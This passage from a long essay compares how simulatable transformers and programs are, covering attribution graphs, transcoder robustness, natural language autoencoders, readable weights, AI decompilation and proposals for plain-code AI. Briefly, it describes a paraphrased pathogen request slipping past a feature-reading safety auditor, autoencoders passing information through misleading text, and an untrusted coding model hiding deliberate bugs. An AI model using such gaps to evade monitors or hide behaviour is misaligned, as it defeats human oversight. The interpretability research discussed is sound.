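For 36 + 59, the graph correctly separated the path that computes the last digit from the path for the rough size, but it could not be used to reliably predict the answer after an intervention. Reversing the features for the final digit 6 disrupted the last-digit path, left the rough-size path mostly intact, and changed the model's answer from 95 to 98. The model would get a last digit of 8 if it used the 9 twice, since 9 + 9 = 18. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for the 9 should produce 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the model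 answered 91.

Broader tests gave similar results. The graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model. When the researchers made the same change in the original model and the corrected replacement, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged quickly over further layers. The tests on individual prompts were also lenient, because the researchers usually changed several features together and chose the layers where the change had the largest effect.

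Merging features across layers makes the graphs easier to read, but it also causes some of the mismatch. For a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then gives Copenhagen, a replacement with separate features for each layer showed a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merged them into features in layer 1. On one prompt of this type, the average path was 2.3 steps long in the cross-layer version and 3.7 in the per-layer version. But the per-layer version also showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer version hid. If the original model does this too, the shorter graph is less faithful, though it is easier to simulate.

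The graphs also don't explain why the model attends to particular earlier words. When Claude 3.5 Haiku follows a second "Aunt" with "Sally", the graph shows that "Sally" came from earlier in the text, but not that the model found it by matching "Aunt". Given a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for the correct option, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Anthropic's team has since developed a way to split attention scores into contributions from pairs of features, which provides part of the missing explanation.

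Error terms can hide part of a computation. When a user disguised a request for malware with odd capitals and scrambled words, the model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to those words. By default, the graph also leaves out inactive features, which can matter to an explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which other features switch off when the model recognises a name. To explain why it answers, a reader has to know what switched those features off.

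Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath discuss replications and extensions of the method by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) provides open software that its developers tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters. In a small evaluation on Gemma-2 2B, *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* reports an average completeness of 0.83 and an average replacement score of 0.53 for two circuits. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes does not come from error terms. The replacement score is stricter and measures how much of the influence on the output leads all the way back to the prompt, so an average of 0.53 means that nearly half the influence came from something the graph did not explain.

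### Testing the stand-in on paraphrases

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) object to the error terms, among other things. They argue that correcting a replacement separately for each input partly defeats its purpose, which was to reproduce the model's mechanism. The replacements they studied were transcoders, which imitate an MLP, and sparse autoencoders, which rebuild the residual stream from features.

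Their opening example is a safety auditor who reads the active features to decide whether to block a request. The features for one sentence concern growing a pathogen. For a slight paraphrase of that sentence, the strongest features concern workplace culture, so the auditor lets the request through.

To see how common such changes are, Ladner and Althoff compared the 20 strongest features before and after a paraphrase, in five families of open models. They scored each pair of lists by dividing the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both lists, so two lists that share 14 features score 14/26, or 0.54. Replacing a single word with a synonym gave average scores between 0.37 and 0.79, so roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 features stayed. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the scores fell to between 0.13 and 0.54.

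This experiment assumes that sentences with the same meaning should activate the same features. That is reasonable only if the model itself treats them alike. GPT-2 changed its predicted next token for 21 per cent of the single-synonym paraphrases, and a faithful description of a model that changes its behaviour ought to change as well. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge this, and their second test compares the replacement with the model directly. For a transcoder T, they look for the smallest number δ such that

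largest difference between MLP(x) and T(x) ≤ δ, for every x in a given set.

The difference between the two output vectors is the largest gap between their corresponding entries. If an MLP returns (0.78, 0) and its transcoder returns (0.70, 0.05), the difference is 0.08. The set is a continuous region that contains the internal vectors for many paraphrases of a sentence, so the claim covers every input in that region, not only the ones somebody tested. A search for bad cases gives a lower bound on δ, and a mathematical proof gives an upper bound.

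In GPT-2, the gap was substantial in every layer and grew in later ones. For the autoencoder at layer 1, it provably stayed below 1, but paraphrases can shift the model's own stream by a similar amount. Retraining an autoencoder at layer 6 with the proof method built in cut the proven limit by about 90 per cent. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to survive every paraphrase in the region, probably because GPT-2 itself is so sensitive to wording.

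The criticism applies most strongly to an auditor who treats a list of features as a reliable reading of the model. It applies less directly to an attribution graph that researchers have tested by intervening in the model on one prompt, and Ameisen and colleagues had already said that matching activity does not guarantee matching mechanisms. The proofs cover only one layer at a time, and the regions are still too small to link into a proof for a whole model. A small δ would show that a transcoder's outputs are close to the MLP's throughout a region, but the transcoder could still compute its outputs differently.

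Cammarata would avoid the problem by studying the network's own neurons. He reports that almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, were easy to interpret, but that ordinary design improvements raised the share to 99 or 100 per cent without a larger model or different training data. If the same is true of language models, researchers may not need a replacement. They would still have to show that their labels for the neurons are accurate and that the neurons work together as described.

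### From mechanisms to text

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. A year later, Lindsey reported that Anthropic's team had found it difficult to fully explain a model's mechanisms, but that translating internal activity into text was proving workable. Anthropic already bases some of its model monitors on such translations, although the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

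In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built one such tool, the natural language autoencoder, from two language models. The first receives a vector from the residual stream and writes a few paragraphs about it. The second receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the vector. Training adjusts both models to make the rebuilt vector as close as possible to the original. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that nobody knows what a vector encodes, so the researchers cannot check the text directly and instead judge it by how closely the rebuilt vector matches the original.

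The translations can be useful for debugging. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The translations of its internal vectors suggested that it represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before any Russian appeared in the answer. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

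The researchers also tested whether the text was related to what the model did next. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the text for the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited the rest of the text to match. They rebuilt vectors from the old and new versions and added the difference to the model's stream. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the new endings made little sense.

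A person who reads about the rabbit may well guess how the poem ends, so a translation can help with forward simulation. But the translation describes the stream at only one position in one layer. It doesn't include the operations that produced that vector or the ones that turn it into the next word, so the reader has no steps to carry out. It is like learning that the subtotal in the shop's program is 42 without seeing how to calculate the tax.

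The explanations are also incomplete. The rebuilt vectors account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals, and the rest may include something the next layer uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations sometimes contain invented details, such as a particular king when the original text mentions only a dynasty. They advise looking for themes that recur at neighbouring tokens.

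Good reconstruction does not rule out such inventions. Before the main training, both models learn from summaries that Claude writes, which gives the explanations their readable style. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* instead started an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, on implausible statements. After the main training, it rebuilt the vectors nearly as well as the ordinary version, although 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible. The two models were evidently passing information through text that would mislead a human reader.

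Producing a translation by hand would be far more work than running the original model. The network that writes the text has the same design as the model it describes, so a 200-token explanation of a single vector takes about 200 passes through a network of that size.

EleutherAI has explored an approach that comes closer to simulation. A language model reads a short description of each feature in a sparse autoencoder and predicts how active the feature should be, and the predictions are then put back into the original model. If the model behaved nearly the same with every feature and every operation between features replaced this way, the descriptions would amount to a rewritten model. But the autoencoder loses some information even before the descriptions are used, and a person making the predictions would have to judge thousands of features at every token.

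## Are programs easier to simulate than transformers?

The usual case for programs rests on four differences between software and trained networks:

1. A program's parts have names that tell a reader what they do.
2. Each part exchanges only a few values with the others.
3. A programmer can stop a program at any line and inspect its state.
4. People wrote the program so that other people could read it.

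A transformer's heads and neurons have no names, every layer can read a stream of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and training rewards good predictions whether or not anyone can understand the result. Programs should therefore be easier to simulate. All four points are true of the shop's five-line program, but they are much less reliable for software in general, and the third is just as true of transformers.

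### Taking the names away

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, disputes the first point in a forum post, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. The post starts with a small causal model. The season affects whether it rains and whether someone runs the sprinkler, either of these can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. The labels make the model look easy to interpret, but the mathematics doesn't use them, so the same model could describe how the season affects exercise and bedroom temperature, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. Wentworth calls the labels "suggestively-named LISP tokens", after an old programming language, and argues that checking whether a node labelled "tree" tracks trees is as hard as checking whether a neuron does.

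The same treatment of the shop's program gives this:

```
a = b × c
d = 0 if a ≥ 50, otherwise 2 × e
f = a + d
g = 0.2 × f
h = f + g
```

A reader who starts with 12, 3 and 3 still gets 50.40 in as many steps as before, but no longer knows that 8.40 of it is tax. For a program this short, Wentworth's argument therefore applies to decomposability but not simulatability.

In a longer program, descriptive names also save steps, since a reader can follow a call to "sort" without reading its code, but not a call to "f17". A misleading name, such as "sort" for a function that also drops duplicates, is worse than a meaningless one.

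Names also bring in knowledge from outside the program. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, had a coding model write small sets of rules for tasks such as predicting who has a high income. When they replaced the names of the features, classes and values with arbitrary identifiers, the rules tended to become less accurate. They conclude that the model had been using prior knowledge of subjects such as income. Without the names, a person reading the rules would presumably be less able to use such knowledge too.

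Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, agrees with the main point of Wentworth's post but thinks its title is too strong. If a probabilistic program with five unlabelled parameters solves the same problem as a neural network with 5,000, the program is obviously easier to interpret. If they have a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is interpretable in any useful sense. At ten seconds per parameter, a person would get through five in under a minute, 5,000 in 14 hours and a trillion in about 1.4 million working years. Byrnes expects a probabilistic model with human-level abilities to have billions of unlabelled nodes learned from data, so today's small, labelled examples are a poor guide to what reading one would be like.

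### Interfaces, state and a chess engine

Wei Dai's worry about spaghetti code also applies to human programmers. Good programmers keep interfaces narrow, but many languages do little to enforce this habit. If any function in a program can change any of 1,000 shared variables, the interface between functions is wider than the one between layers of the small copying transformer, which pass on 64 numbers per position.

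A transformer's state is easier to inspect than that of a lot of software. The same weights and text always give the same values, apart from small rounding differences, and a researcher can save all of them. A web service may depend on the time of day, the contents of a database and which of two customers clicked first, so a programmer may never be able to reproduce a failed run. However, a program's saved values are usually easier to understand than a transformer's.

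Some programs also contain neural networks, so calling something a program does not settle how much of it a person can follow. Stockfish, a chess program, searches through possible moves and scores how good each position is. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes the two ways it could calculate this score from August 2020. The classical evaluation combined chess concepts that experts had written by hand. The new one was a neural network that took basic inputs, such as where the pieces stand, and had learned from millions of evaluated positions. Both return one number to the same search, so a reader who treats the evaluation as a primitive can follow the search equally well with either. But a reader who wants to know why a position scored 1.3 would find named concepts in the classical evaluation and a file of weights in the network.

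### One function in three forms

The fourth point is about who made something and why, and people can also write weights that are meant to be read. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, had an AI agent set the weights of small transformers directly in code, without training. One of these transformers finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. It uses an ancient method that replaces the pair (a, b) with their difference followed by the smaller number, and repeats this until the second number is zero. Starting from (18, 12), it produces (6, 12), (6, 6), (0, 6) and (6, 0), so the answer is 6.

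The agent built this as one block of three neurons, repeated 1,000 times. Leaving out the parts that read and write digits, here is the method as source code, as machine code for an ordinary x86 processor, and as one possible set of weights for such a block:

```
SOURCE CODE
repeat until b is 0:
    a, b = |a − b|, min(a, b)
return a

MACHINE CODE
85 F6 74 10 89 F8 29 F0 0F 4C F7 89
C7 F7 DF 0F 48 F8 EB EC 89 F8 C3

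NETWORK WEIGHTS
first matrix:    (1, −1)   (−1, 1)   (0, 1)
second matrix:   (1, 1, 0)   (0, −1, 1)
```

The block computes its result the way an MLP does. For 18 and 12, the first matrix gives 6, −6 and 12. The −6 becomes zero, and the second matrix returns the correct result, (6, 12).

| Form | Work for 18 and 12 | Time at ten seconds per step |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | 13 subtractions and comparisons | about 2 minutes |
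| Machine code | 40 instructions | nearly 7 minutes, plus looking up the codes |
| Network weights | 12,000 multiplications | 33 hours |

All three forms compute the same function for numbers up to 999. (They can differ for larger numbers. Given 2,000 and 1, the network runs out of repetitions and returns 1,000.) But a person can work through one form in two minutes, while another takes most of a working week. Simulatability is therefore a property of a representation, and it makes little sense to ask whether the greatest common divisor is simulatable. Kohler and colleagues unfolded policies into plain Python, which is a way to keep the form of the code from determining the result of the comparison.

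A clever reader can do much better with the weights. Anyone who notices that a block leaves (6, 0) unchanged can stop after five blocks, or ten minutes. A reader who sees that the row (1, −1) computes "a minus b" can work out the source code and no longer needs the matrices. This is easy here because there are only 12 weights and somebody chose them for a reason.

The agent's transformers for 13 such tasks, including sorting and multiplication, were each fully accurate on 2,000 new examples. The smallest ones had a median of 166 parameters. To test whether the transformers were readable, Mehta and colleagues had a language model describe each one in at most 200 words, then gave only the description and the task to a fresh session, which rebuilt the transformer. The rebuilt versions were also fully accurate, but that is weak evidence because the agent could solve these tasks without the description.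 Their size is more informative, since they had on average 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, compared with 2,043 times for versions rebuilt without the description.

The method did less well with language. Its best model for judging film reviews has neurons for 1,515 hand-written word patterns. Unlike Mueller's keyword program, it also has a rule that reverses praise after a word such as "not". The agent's models did worse at deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing than always giving the most common answer would. So readable weights are possible, but so far mainly for tasks that a programmer already knows how to do.

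### Matching the bytes

The same function can be easy to follow in one form and hard in another, so the practical problem is often translating it into the easier form. In 2026, AI made this translation much easier for machine code. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* reports that projects to recover the source code of GoldenEye 007, Super Smash Bros. Melee and Halo reached major milestones within a few weeks, and that one developer with 17 AI agents rebuilt a playable Call of Duty game from 2009. Many of these projects build on five or six years of work by volunteers.

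Most of them aim for a matching decompilation, source code that compiles to the same bytes as the original game. An agent can write a function, compile it, compare the bytes and try again for hours without human help. A match is also stronger evidence than researchers usually have for a program extracted from a transformer, because identical bytes behave identically on every input. Huang and colleagues could only compare their programs with the models on test inputs.

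But a match doesn't show whether a person can read the result. In the source code above, someone could rename a and b to "zq7" and "temp_41" and still get the same 23 bytes. The names are not in the machine code, so comparing bytes can't distinguish good names from bad ones. Manhas (2026) notes that compilers also remove other information when they optimise a program, which makes the recovered code less clear. In one such project, described on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, a good match should also look like something a developer of the period would plausibly have written, with simple control flow and sensible data structures. Software can count lines or ask a language model for its opinion, but it has no correct answer against which to check plausibility.

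The hobbyists' own website, Decomp.dev, shows what happens when people focus on the part of the work that software can check. The site tracked how much of each game volunteers had matched. In October 2026 its administrator announced that it would close. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the administrator told users AI had turned the work into a "hollow numbers game". The administrator did not say that AI writes bad code, and recent models can write natural code, but only with enough guidance, and people still have to review it.

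### Code too large for one person

Even well-written source code can be too long to read. *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies estimating that developers spend 52 to 70 per cent of their time understanding existing code. Nobody simulates a modern game engine by hand. One frame at ordinary high-definition resolution has about two million pixels, so at ten seconds per pixel, a person would need nearly three working years to draw it.

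Programmers nevertheless understand game engines one module at a time, as engineers do with laptops in Filan's comparison. Someone who wants to know why a ball bounces too high can read the physics code, try it by hand on one ball and one floor, and ignore the code that draws shadows. This makes the engine more decomposable than a transformer, in which nobody can yet point to the module for bouncing balls. It also makes small parts of the engine simulatable, but the engine as a whole still fails Lipton's standard.

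In *Constructability*, Segerie and Gédéon propose building AI systems that people can understand in this way. A powerful coding model, confined to a laboratory, would write a second AI system in plain code through a series of pull requests (proposed changes that someone must approve). People and other models would review each change, and automatic tests and simulations would check for faults. Only the plain-code system would leave the laboratory. If a program for scoring job applications marked down women, a reviewer could find the rule responsible and delete it without retraining anything.

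For Segerie and Gédéon, the crux is whether plain code can be good enough, and they admit that a plain-code system that beats the Go program AlphaZero might be extremely difficult to write. Their best example is the chess program Stockfish, which gained nearly 800 points on the Elo scale of playing strength over its first ten versions, while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. However, Stockfish's developers later announced in the release notes for version 16.1 that they had removed the handwritten evaluation and now relied entirely on neural networks. *sf wiki exploration nnue training outer flow*, a forum post that reproduces some of Stockfish's documentation, rates the handwritten version about 250 Elo points below the neural-network one. By the usual formula, the stronger side would score about 81 per cent in a match, counting draws as half.

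Segerie and Gédéon's prototype flower recogniser has the same problem. Separate small networks detect petals, the central disk, leaves and stems, and further networks of 25 parameters combine the results. Segerie and Gédéon could replace the petal detector with one trained on slightly different data without a noticeable loss, so the modules seem to have usable contracts. But the whole system was right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for an ordinary network of up to 1,000 parameters, so it made three times as many errors. The detectors are also still networks, of 960 parameters each, and nobody has written a petal detector in plain code.

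The other doubt is about size. To argue that plain code could hold enough knowledge, Segerie and Gédéon imagine a person who learns one concept a minute for 20 years, or about ten million concepts. At ten lines each, this comes to 100 million lines, about the size of Apple's macOS. A person who read one line every ten seconds would need 139 working years to finish, so AI would do most of the reviewing. One commenter brought up the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in code that looks innocent. If the coding model cannot be trusted, reviewers have to catch every bug, because any bug might be deliberate.

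The idea already works for narrow tasks. Kumar and colleagues' rule sets had a median of 4.5 to 13.5 rules, depending on the setting, and were competitive with the best older rule-learning methods. A person can apply a rule set by checking each rule and adding up the weights of those that fit. *Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) describes a similar approach to data analysis, in which a language model writes the code once and the validated code then runs without the model.

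Lango and Dušek (2025), in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, went a little further by having LLM agents write Python programs to replace a neural network that generates text. The programs, 168 lines long on average, turn database entries such as "Chopin, birthplace, Poland" into sentences. After getting to know one of these programs, two software engineers looked at 25 outputs, each with one word highlighted, and tried to find the line of code that produced the word. They succeeded every time, in 9.6 seconds on average. The researchers checked each answer by deleting the line and seeing whether the word disappeared, so the result doesn't depend on the engineers' impressions. The test had only two participants, and the time excludes their preparation. Still, nobody could do anything similar with the neural network that these programs replaced. In a check of 100 outputs, human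 judges found no invented facts in the program's sentences and major ones in 40 per cent of the network's.

### When AI writes the code

In ordinary software, at least one person usually understood each part when they wrote it. AI assistance weakens this assumption. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested this with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java program alone and another with a chatbot, and read only the description of a third task. The researchers then planted four errors in both programs and five in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participant to find them.

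| Code | Errors found | Average time on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with the chatbot | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

People knew the chatbot's code less well than their own, but much better than a program they had not seen before. Memory was part of the reason. They said they had remembered the original code for 59 per cent of the errors they found in their own work, but for only 34 per cent in the chatbot's. The chatbot also saved them about ten minutes of programming and added half a minute of looking for errors, so using it was worthwhile on tasks this small. Oertel and colleagues suspect that the disadvantage grows with the size of the system, but they did not test this. One participant said that human-written code was easier to understand and gave as an example the unseen program, which was also written by a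 language model.

Other experiments had similar results. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, 2026), students who used ChatGPT scored higher on programming tasks than those who did not (89 against 69 per cent), but recalled less of the work immediately afterwards (41 against 53 per cent). In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people who used a coding agent scored an average of about 0.59 out of 1 at recognising their own code, while people who used a chatbot scored about 0.96. The agent users' code was also longer and more complex, probably because they had finished more of the task.

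Qiao and colleagues gave 15 graduate students an unfamiliar web application of 3,818 lines. With GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, the students completed more of the work but understood the application no better, even though they always used Copilot in the second session, when the code was already somewhat familiar. After writing some code, the students who understood the application best went back to look at code 4.7 times as often as those who understood it least. Checking may improve understanding, or people who understand more may know what to check.

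These experiments mostly measure what people know about code they have just produced. They do not show that AI-written code is harder for a newcomer to work through, and the 9.6-second result in Lango and Dušek's test suggests that it can be easy. The same program is equally simulatable whoever wrote it. But when an AI wrote it, there may be no colleague who can explain it, or who would have noticed that a function doesn't do what its name suggests.

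### The same questions for both

A fair comparison has to put the same questions to the program and to the transformer:

| Question | In a program, check | In a transformer, check |
|---|---|---|
| What does the reader get? | Source or machine code, and any weights or data files it loads | Raw weights, an extracted program, or a graph for one prompt |
| What could they still work out if random strings replaced every name? | Variables, functions and comments | Labels for features, neurons and heads |
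| How much passes between the parts? | Arguments, results and shared variables | Numbers in the residual stream that later parts use |
| How long is the longest run that matters? | Loops and rare branches | Parameters used per token, and the number of tokens |
| Which steps may the reader skip, and who has tested them? | Library functions and their contracts | Named operations and their match with the model |
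| Has anyone who didn't build it worked through new inputs correctly? | Readers without the author's help | Readers without the model's output |
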